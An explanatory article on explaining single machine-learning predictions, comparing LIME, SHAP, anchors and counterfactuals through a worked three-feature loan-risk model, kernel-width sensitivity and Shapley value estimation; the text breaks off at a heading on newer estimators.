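# LIME, SHAP and the alternatives: explaining a single prediction by contributions, rules or contrasts

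## One prediction, three forms of explanation

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes one case, such as a loan application, and gives every piece of information in it a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Software then lists the numbers, largest first. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) from 2017. Other methods produce an if-then rule that was enough for the result, or a statement of what would have changed it. All of these methods belong to explainable AI (XAI), a field that tries to show people why a model produced its output.

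### From features to a score

A trained model can be treated as a function that takes in *features*, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a patch of an image, and returns a score or a class. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) write the model as a function π on m features. Feature i takes its values from a set Dᵢ, so π assigns a value to every input in the product D₁ × … × Dₘ. Explaining a prediction means explaining an *instance*, which is a pair (v, p) where v is one particular input and p = π(v) is the model's prediction for it.

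A loan model with three yes/no features is small enough for anyone to check by hand. Let A = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, B = 1 if the applicant has high debt, and C = 1 if the applicant has held the current job for under a year. Otherwise each is 0. The model's score is a risk,

risk = 0.1 + 0.5·A·B + 0.2·C,

and the bank refuses the loan when the risk is 0.5 or more. There are eight possible cases:

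| A: missed payment | B: high debt | C: job under a year | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | loan granted |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | loan granted |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | loan granted |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | loan granted |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | loan granted |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | loan granted |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | loan refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | loan refused |

The applicant who wants an explanation is in the last row, with A = B = C = 1, a risk of 0.8 and no loan. We also assume that the eight cases are equally common, to keep the arithmetic easy. Real borrowers would not be spread so evenly, since people with high debt presumably miss more payments.

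The formula contains an *interaction*. A missed payment and high debt together add 0.5 to the risk, but neither adds anything alone. A short job adds 0.2 to anyone's risk but never changes the bank's decision, which is the same in any two rows that differ only in C.

A one-line formula doesn't need LIME or SHAP, because a simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Commercial models are often more complex. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, with 32% of all reported uses. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds of them. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of non-linear steps, and Pérez-Cruz, Prenio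 and colleagues (2025), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations*, conclude that no one can trace its output back to combinations of inputs with certainty. Even a weighted sum becomes unreadable once hundreds of features contribute significantly to it, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME.

### Explaining after the fact and from outside

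One way round the difficulty is to use only models that people can read, such as a short decision tree. The other is to keep the complex model and explain its outputs afterwards, or *post hoc*. A post hoc explanation may be global, covering the model's general behaviour, or local, covering the inputs that drove one output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think global explanations matter more to developers and regulators, and local ones matter more to a customer who wants to know about one credit decision.

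Explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the whole model. We can explain why a model classes the sentence "This is not bad." as positive without being able to describe everything the model does with English. But a local explanation may not carry over to other cases, and a feature that matters greatly across the whole model may hardly matter in a single case. Users often blur this distinction. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a systematic review, found that SHAP was the most common explanation method for such models, but that researchers usually presented it as a ranking of features for the whole model rather than an explanation of one patient's prediction.

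Explaining one prediction can still expose a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

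LIME is also *model-agnostic*, as is SHAP in its general form, meaning that it needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, not its internal workings. A program feeds the model *perturbations*, which are altered copies of the input, and records how the output changes. LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), defended this approach in a separate position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argued first that it lets engineers use whatever model is most accurate. This matters for text, because no short set of rules can handle the vocabulary of a language, let alone negation. They also argued that the explanation can use different terms from the model, so that a reader sees words even where the model works on embeddings, the strings of numbers that represent words inside it. Finally, the explanation's length can suit the reader. They cite one user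 who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

Their remaining arguments are that a firm can keep the same form of explanation when it replaces its model, and that it can compare two candidate models on equal terms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) had already made much the same point in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, arguing that without a general method, users must learn a new kind of explanation each time a different type of model replaces the old one.

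The position paper concedes three points to the other side. A flexible model may use the same feature differently in different cases, so that its local explanations seem to contradict one another. Law or ethics may require an exact explanation, which an approximation made from outside the model cannot provide. And a readable model with a few well-chosen features may be the better choice when it is as accurate as a black box. The last point matters for lending, where the data are often a table of features that loan officers already understand.

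A survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offers a little evidence from practice. It covered 43 people with experience of explainability. Of the nine who used only readable models, seven said these had helped significantly, against 15 of the 34 who used post hoc methods. Nine people are very few, and they may have had easier problems. The case for model-agnostic methods is strongest for text and images, and for models that a firm buys and can query but not inspect. Third parties supplied a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey.

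### A list, a rule or a contrast

A feature's *contribution*, or attribution, is the number a method assigns to it for one prediction. A *contribution list* orders features by the size of their contributions and shows how much each counted towards the score. In the LIME paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a similar list for a passenger on the Titanic. The overall survival rate was 32%, and the model gave this passenger a 67% chance of survival. Her sex accounted for the increase, while her third-class ticket and, slightly, her being an adult lowered her chance.

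A rule gives conditions that were enough for the prediction. An *anchor* is a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used such rules to explain a model of 400 trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out bad. For one borrower, the rule was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan. For another, predicted to be a good loan, the rule combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000. An anchor doesn't give a number for each feature, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. An *abductive explanation* is stricter than an anchor. It is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and removing any of them would lose the guarantee.

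The third form, the *contrastive explanation*, answers the question "why this result rather than that one?" It is often a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the input that gets a different prediction. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the example of a borrower earning £30,000 a year who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

For the refused applicant in the loan model, a list would divide some or all of the 0.8 score among the missed payment, the high debt and the short job. A rule would name facts that are enough for a refusal, and a contrast would name a change that would get the loan approved. The list explains the score, while the rule and the contrast explain the decision and therefore depend on the bank's cut-off. The short job raises every applicant's risk but changes nobody's decision. That increase is a reason to mention it when explaining the score, but not when explaining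 the decision.

### Origins and present use

General methods for explaining single predictions are older than LIME. Two appeared in 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues. Both measured a feature's contribution by perturbing that feature alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed how this fails on the expression (1 OR 1). If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so each value gets a contribution of zero, although together they determine the result. Their remedy was to look at every subset of the features and share out the change in prediction among them using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. Since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, they estimated the contributions from a sample.

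LIME, published in 2016, instead fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. A year later Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, the earlier game-theory methods and several techniques for neural networks all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a number for each feature. They proposed SHAP as the common standard. In 2018 the inventors of LIME introduced Anchors, having come to think that a list of weights leaves people unsure which other cases it applies to. In the same year Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued for counterfactuals in a law journal.

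Contribution lists are now the most familiar of the three forms. Among the 34 users of post hoc methods in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project and 26.5% had used counterfactuals. The sample is small and mostly academic. More than half of these users had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. SHAP is especially common in the sciences. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) identified 56 papers that used explainable AI to form new hypotheses, and 39 of them relied on SHAP. However, "SHAP" was one of the search terms, which must have raised its share.

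### How to judge an explanation

The first test of an explanation is *fidelity*, how closely it matches what the model does. An explanation's popularity is not evidence that it is right. The second test is *stability*, how little the explanation changes when nothing that should matter has changed, such as when the same method is run twice on the same applicant. Brevity also matters, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at once. These qualities can conflict. For example, a printout of every parameter has perfect fidelity but is too long to be useful, and a single sentence can be stable but false.

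An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps a person do something better. In the anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues propose testing whether people can predict the model's output on cases they have not seen. They measure human precision, the share of correct predictions among the cases where people feel confident enough to answer. Another test is whether the explanation helps people act, for example by helping a doctor recognize when to overrule the model or a refused applicant see what to change.

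Researchers run such tests much less often than they check fidelity. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 56% claimed to test fidelity but only 11% claimed to have run a user study. Even fidelity is hard to check for a large model, because there is no agreed standard for a correct explanation and a misleading one can look plausible. It is easier to check for the loan model, because its eight rows cover all of its behaviour and anyone can compare an explanation with them.

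## How LIME produces its list

LIME approximates the complex model near one input with a weighted sum that a person can read. This sum is the *surrogate model*, and its weights are the contributions in the list. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, divides the procedure into four steps: express the input in readable parts, make perturbations, fit the surrogate to the model's outputs for those perturbations, and display the surrogate's weights. Each variant in the survey changes at least one of these steps. The survey counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

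### Readable parts and perturbations

Ribeiro and colleagues separate the features the model uses from the *interpretable representation*, a row of ones and zeros recording which readable parts of the input are present. These parts are words in a text and superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels) in an image. A row of all ones represents the original input. Changing a 1 to a 0 deletes the word or greys out the patch, and the software then rebuilds an ordinary text or image for the model to score.

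An income has no obvious "off" value, so the standard software divides the values in each numerical column into bins. By default these are quartiles, each holding a quarter of the training data. A 1 then means that the perturbed income falls in the same bin as the applicant's, and a 0 means that it falls in a different one. The list therefore gives a contribution for, say, "income between £22,000 and £31,000" rather than for income as such. In a column of categories, a 1 means that the perturbed category is the same as the applicant's.

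For texts and images, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep and then which ones. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the different method used for tables. For each column, the software picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin and cut off at its edges. Because it does this for each column separately, some perturbations combine values that no real applicant would have together. The model then scores every perturbation, which can be slow. In 2016, a laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations, but about ten minutes for one image classified by Google's Inception network.

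### The objective

The surrogate should match the model closely near the input and also be short. Ribeiro and colleagues combine the two demands in one formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the complex model, whose output might be a risk or the probability of a class. G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or small decision trees, and g is any member of it. The loss L measures how badly g approximates f near x. The weighting πₓ defines "near" and is unrelated to the π that stood for the model earlier. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a sum. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty.

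When g is a weighted sum, the loss is a weighted squared error, added up over all the perturbations:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The surrogate takes each perturbation as z′, a row of ones and zeros, and the model takes it as z, the rebuilt text, image or table row. D is the distance between the perturbation and the original input, and σ is the *kernel width*. The weight is 1 for a perturbation identical to the input, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ, so a small σ makes the surrogate fit mainly the closest perturbations.

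In the 2016 paper, the penalty Ω is zero for a sum of up to K features and infinite for a longer one. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing a vast number of combinations, so LIME makes an approximate choice with a Lasso, a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes this penalty until K features have nonzero weights. The penalty also shrinks those weights, so LIME discards them and refits the K features by weighted least squares. The analyst chooses K, ideally with the reader in mind.

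### The loan model

For the refused applicant, A = B = C = 1. Let "absent" mean set to 0, let the perturbations be all eight cases in the table, and let D² be the number of features changed. Each change then multiplies a case's weight by exp(−1/σ²). Under these weights each feature is present in a share p of the neighbourhood, independently of the other two, where

p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

A missed payment adds 0.5 to the risk only when high debt is also present. High debt is present in a share p of the neighbourhood, so the average effect of a missed payment, which is its coefficient, is 0.5p. The same argument gives 0.5p for high debt. A short job adds 0.2 in every case, so its coefficient is 0.2 at any width.

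| Width σ | Weight of a case with one change | Coefficient of A, and of B | Coefficient of C | R² | Surrogate's risk for the applicant (true risk 0.80) | Surrogate's risk when A = B = C = 0 (true risk 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.76 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| all cases weighted equally | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 | −0.03 |

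R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. The applicant and the bank's model are the same in every row, and only the analyst's choice of σ changes. That choice moves the missed payment's contribution from slightly larger than the short job's to more than twice as large. With K = 2, the short job would not appear in the list.

It would also disappear if LIME explained the decision instead of the score. Let f be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. At σ = 1, the missed payment and the high debt then get 0.73 each. The short job correctly gets 0, because it never changes the decision.

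LIME's coefficients don't capture the interaction at any kernel width. In the bank's model, clearing the missed payment, the high debt or both lowers this applicant's risk by 0.5. The coefficients at σ = 0.5 are nearly right for one change, but a reader who adds them up will expect a fall of 0.98 from making both. With equal weights, the two coefficients add up to the correct 0.5, but each is half the effect of a single change. The list also gives no sign that an interaction exists, because a model that simply added 0.37, 0.37 and 0.20 would get the same list as the bank's model at σ = 1.

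### The software's defaults

Most users never choose the width σ, because the software has a default. According to the documentation of the Python package lime, the version for tables makes 5,000 perturbations, lists up to ten features and sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. For images, the defaults are 1,000 perturbations and a width of 0.25. The package fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found that at the default settings for tables, this penalty is too weak to make a visible difference.

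The package also selects features differently from the 2016 paper. The Lasso is available but not the default. For a list of up to six features, the package adds them one at a time. For a longer list, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest product of weight and value.

The width also means different things in the paper and in the software. The source code of the R package lime (2022) takes the square root of the paper's weighting formula, which halves the exponent, and Garreau and von Luxburg give an equivalent formula for the Python default. A width of 1 in the software therefore corresponds to about 1.41 in the paper. For the three columns of the loan model, the default width is 1.30, which would give the missed payment a coefficient of 0.29.

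Researchers often override these settings. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 perturbations and a width of 0.1. Researchers who report only that they "used LIME" leave out much of what determined the list.

### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review. On average, LIME's lists included more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in simple models of text, but the researchers did not check whether it gave those features the right weights.

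The next test used the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". The researchers made a second version after removing many such words from the training data by hand. On held-out posts, the original was right 94% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%, so anyone judging by test accuracy would have picked the original. On the web pages about Christianity and atheism, the cleaned version did better, at 69.0% against 57.3%.

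Workers recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each explanation showed up to six words, and a hundred people took part in each condition. Most chose correctly. They did better when an algorithm had picked the posts to cover many important words than when the posts were random, and better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. But the simpler method also worked well, which means that much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable explanation.

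Other workers improved the faulty classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each produced a new classifier, five more people revised each one, and a third round brought the total to 250. Each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of work, and average accuracy on the web pages rose.

In the best-known test of LIME, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including one husky mistaken for a wolf and one wolf mistaken for a husky, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

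The study had no control group that simply looked at the pictures twice, and being asked the same questions again may have made some students suspicious. The flaw was also easy to display because it occupied a visible part of the image. These experiments made a good case in 2016 that LIME can expose a model's reliance on something irrelevant. A loan officer comparing a contribution of 0.37 with one of 0.20 also needs the numbers to be right, and the better evidence on that is mathematical.

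### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of perturbations grows. They began with a slightly simplified LIME for tabular data and a model that is itself a weighted sum, so that the right answer is known. The coefficients were proportional to the model's own weights, and features the model ignored got coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise.

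But the proportion differs from feature to feature. One of their models had ten features and computed 10x₁ − 10x₂. LIME gave about 11.4 to the first feature and −4.1 to the second, although the two are equally strong. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero. This happens because LIME compares the model's output inside the input's bin with its output outside. Changing the width shifts the centre of the weighted perturbations, and at 0.53 that centre lay in the middle of the second feature's bin. The feature's average value was then the same inside the bin as outside, so its coefficient was zero. The two researchers concluded that users should not infer much from the exact size of a coefficient.

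The simplified version measured the actual distance between a perturbation and the input, whereas the default software counts how many columns have changed bin. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with the default weights, the width can no longer reduce the coefficient of a linear model's feature to zero, but the number of bins still can. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input lies just above 0. With four bins, the input's bin has an average of 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is 3.33 times the model's weight. With five bins, the input's bin is centred on 0 and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however large the model's weight is.

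At large widths, a coefficient is the model's average output for perturbations in the input's bin minus its average output for the others. In the loan model, the average risk is 0.45 with a missed payment and 0.20 without one, which gives the 0.25 in the last row of the table.

This meaning has two awkward consequences. First, applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same list, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. Second, a feature can get a contribution even where changing it would not change the model's output. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function that was flat except for one bump, and LIME reported a large contribution at points far from the bump that shared a bin with it along one axis. The same happens with the loan model for an applicant with A = B = C = 0. At σ = 1, LIME reports that having no missed payment lowers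 this applicant's risk by 0.13, yet a missed payment alone would leave the risk at 0.1.

For nonlinear models, the sign of a coefficient can also depend on the width. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, then ran LIME on the rest at two widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so an applicant could be told that the same fact had helped or hurt, depending on the width.

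The theory for other kinds of data is more favourable, though it covers fewer models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proved that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees that classify text. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that when the model is smooth, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a separate technique that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. Together, the results support using LIME to estimate the direction and rough size of a feature's effect when the model is close to a weighted sum around the input. A user who doesn't know whether the model meets that condition can rerun LIME at several widths and distrust any feature whose coefficient changes sign.

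### How local the list is, and how well it fits

Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large one and consider the default satisfactory, because at very small widths the coefficients shrink to zero. The ridge penalty can cause this, since it outweighs the altered cases once they carry almost no weight. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) that the default is too large to count as local.

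Some arithmetic supports the objection. In a table with 20 numerical columns, a random perturbation keeps each value in its original bin with a probability of one in four, so it typically changes 15 of the 20. At the default width, such a perturbation gets a weight of 0.51, hardly less than the 0.64 given to one that changes only ten columns. Nearly all of LIME's evidence therefore comes from cases that differ from the applicant in most columns, and the weighting does little to correct this. The list describes how the model treats such bins across the whole data set more than how it behaves near the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats locality as a modelling assumption about which perturbations should count as near, not as a geometric fact.

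Shrestha and colleagues measured how far the surrogate's predicted probabilities were from the model's on 50,000 points around each input. For a neural network trained on a wine data set with 13 features, LIME's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.262 at a width of 1 and 0.499 at the default. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, so LIME's surrogate at the default width was almost useless as an imitation of the network.

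They also compared two remedies. LEMON, an earlier method, keeps the weighted sum but draws its perturbations from the neighbourhood itself, and it reduced the error at the default width to 0.273. Their own method also uses a nonlinear surrogate, and it reduced the error to 0.202. In this example, better sampling accounted for most of the reduction. A nonlinear surrogate is also harder to read, since the effect of a feature is no longer a single number.

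LIME's surrogate can disagree with the model even at the input it is explaining. In the loan example at σ = 1, the surrogate gives the applicant a risk of 0.76, while the model gives 0.80. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with linear explanations anchored to the model's output at that input. On four benchmarks, LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the anchored explanations at every width. More perturbations did not help LIME, which had a higher error with 100,000 samples than the anchored explanations had with 100.

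A user can check for some of these problems, because lime returns both R² and the surrogate's prediction for the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit along with the explanation. A low R² is a good reason to distrust the list, since the weighted sum then misses much of what the model does even among the perturbations. A high R² is a weaker reason to trust it, because R² measures the fit only on the cases that carry weight. At σ = 0.5 the loan model's surrogate has an R² of 0.99, but it predicts a risk of −0.38 for an applicant with no missed payment, no high debt and a longer time in the job.

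## How SHAP divides a prediction among the features

LIME's numbers don't have to add up to the model's output. For the refused applicant, the surrogate at σ = 1 fell 0.04 short. SHAP requires its contributions to add up exactly, and it uses a rule from game theory to divide the prediction among the features.

### Players who join in every order

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group earns among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose a baker working alone earns £100 a day, a driver working alone earns nothing, and the two together earn £300. If the baker joins first, the baker adds £100 and the driver adds £200. If the driver joins first, the driver adds nothing and the baker adds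 £300. A person's *Shapley value* is the average of what they add over all the orders of joining, which is £200 for the baker and £100 for the driver.

For M players, let v(S) be the worth of a set S, meaning what its members earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all M! joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

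### From players to features

To apply the formula to a model, SHAP treats the features as players in a game. The worth of a set of features is the model's expected output when we know only the applicant's values for those features. If we know none of the values, this is the model's average output, which SHAP calls the base value, and if we know all of them, it is the model's output for this applicant.

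In the loan model, this means fixing the known features at 1 and averaging over the rest. If we know only that the applicant has missed a payment, four of the eight cases remain, with risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.45.

| Known features | Average risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0.325 |
| A (missed payment) | 0.45 |
| B (high debt) | 0.45 |
| C (job under a year) | 0.425 |
| A and B | 0.70 |
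| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.55 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

Three features can join in six orders, and each step adds the difference between two rows of that table:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
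| C, B, A | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.1875** | **0.1875** | **0.10** |

The missed payment and the high debt raise the predicted risk more together than separately, so whichever is added later raises it twice as much. SHAP treats them equally by averaging over the orders. The three contributions add up to 0.475, the difference between the average risk of 0.325 and this applicant's 0.80.

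LIME gave the short job 0.20, twice its SHAP value of 0.10, because LIME compares having a short job with not having one, while SHAP compares this applicant with the average over all applicants, half of whom have short jobs. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, here 0.2 × (1 − 0.5). An applicant with a longer time in the job would get −0.10. The sizes of LIME and SHAP contributions are therefore not comparable, even for the same applicant and model.

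SHAP can also explain the bank's decision instead of the score. If the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, the average output is 0.25. The missed payment and the high debt then contribute 0.375 each, and the short job contributes 0.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by three properties that they think any contribution list should have. *Local accuracy* means that the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output for the input. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the original input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the review, gets a contribution of zero. Missingness has no effect on the loan model because every applicant has a value for all three features. An applicant with C = 0 still has a value for C, so C can get a nonzero contribution.

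*Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in a new model as it did in the old one, its contribution must not fall. Some older methods for decision trees break this rule because they credit each feature with the change in the average output as the input passes down the tree. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) points out that this resembles using a single joining order.

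For example, a tree that splits on high debt before missed payments would give the applicant's missed payment a credit of 0.25. If the bank then raises the interaction in its model from 0.5 to 0.6, and the new tree happens to split on missed payments first, that credit falls to 0.15 even though the missed payment now matters more in the model. The missed payment's Shapley value rises from 0.1875 to 0.225.

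Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley values are the only contributions with all three properties. Their theorem assumes that someone has already decided how to remove a feature, which fixes the worth of every set in the game, but it doesn't help with that decision. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently define different games, and each can correctly claim to have the unique answer for their own game. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against confusing properties of the game with properties of the model.

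The theorem also supports the Shapley value only to the extent that the properties it assumes are desirable. The *Banzhaf value*, an older alternative from game theory, gives every set equal weight instead of averaging over joining orders. In a game where three players earn 1 together and any smaller group earns nothing, the Shapley value gives each player a third, while the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter and leaves a quarter unassigned. Both rank the players the same way in this game, so either works for someone who only wants a ranking. The argument for the Shapley value is strongest when the contributions need to add up to the total, as when a bank wants to account for a score of 0.80 instead of the usual 0.325.

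SHAP accounts for the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline, which usually takes a long list. Any feature that changes the worth of some set of features normally gets a nonzero contribution, so a model with 101 features typically produces about 101 entries. LIME can list only six features because its numbers don't have to add up to a total. If entries are left out of a SHAP list, the rest no longer add up to the gap, unless the software combines the small ones in a line for "other features".

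The list also doesn't show interactions, because the effect of the interaction between the missed payment and the high debt is split equally between them. An extended version reports interactions separately. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), from the University of Washington, presented TreeExplainer, software that calculates these interaction values for models made of decision trees. For the refused applicant, the missed payment and the high debt would get 0.125 each on their own and another 0.125 as a pair, while the short job would keep its 0.10. The total is still 0.475. The extended list is much longer, though, since 20 features form 190 pairs.

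### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

Calculating exact Shapley values requires finding the worth of every set of features, and M features form 2^M sets. The loan model has eight sets. Twenty features form about a million sets, and thirty form more than a billion, which would take about 12 days to work through at a thousandth of a second per set. Finding the worth of one set, which we call an *evaluation*, may also take many model calls. If the software averages over 50 rows of background data, each evaluation takes 50 calls.

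Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, *KernelSHAP*, avoids most of this work by treating the problem as a regression. It looks for the weighted sum

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the features i in S

that best matches the worths v(S), with squared errors weighted by

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ].

Here "M choose |S|" is the number of sets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the sum to equal the base value for the empty set and the model's output for the full set. With these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values.

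In the loan model, the six remaining sets all get a weight of 1/3. The weighted sum with coefficients 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.10 matches the worth of {C} and of {A, B} exactly and overshoots the other four by 0.0625. No other weighted sum that meets the two constraints has a smaller squared error. The coefficients are still the correct Shapley values despite the misfit, as long as the regression includes every set. In practice, KernelSHAP samples the sets, and a worse fit then generally means a larger error in the coefficients.

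KernelSHAP's regression has the same form as LIME's, but it has no penalty for complexity, no kernel width to choose and very different weights. LIME gives more weight to perturbations that resemble the input, while KernelSHAP gives the most weight to sets that contain very few or nearly all of the applicant's values. With 15 features, a set containing only one of those values gets the same weight as a set missing only one, and about 1,700 times the weight of a particular set of seven. KernelSHAP explains a single prediction, but it is not local in LIME's sense, because much of its evidence comes from inputs that share almost nothing with the applicant.

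### Sampling orders and pairing sets

*Permutation sampling* also saves work. It draws a joining order at random, adds the features one at a time and records the change at each step. One pass gives an estimate for every feature, and the estimates always add up to the right total. Averaging over more passes makes them more precise.

Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate. In the loan model, the missed payment contributes 0.125 in the order A, B, C and 0.25 in the reverse, so the average over these two orders is already the exact 0.1875. The average is exact because each of the two interacting features comes before the other in one of the orders. One order and its reverse are enough for any model whose interactions involve at most two features at a time.

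KernelSHAP has a similar trick called *paired sampling*. Whenever it evaluates a set of features, it also evaluates the complement, the set of all the other features. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that pairing cut the squared error of their own version of KernelSHAP by a factor of about four or more.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. The Shapley formula can be rearranged so that every set appears only in a comparison with its complement. For the missed payment, the rearranged sum is

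⅓·[v(ABC) − v(none)] + ⅙·[v(AB) − v(C)] + ⅙·[v(AC) − v(B)] + ⅓·[v(A) − v(BC)],

which again comes to 0.1875. Anything that a set and its complement have in common cancels out. An estimator that evaluates sets singly has to spend part of its budget on this common part, which has no effect on the answer.

### The newest estimators

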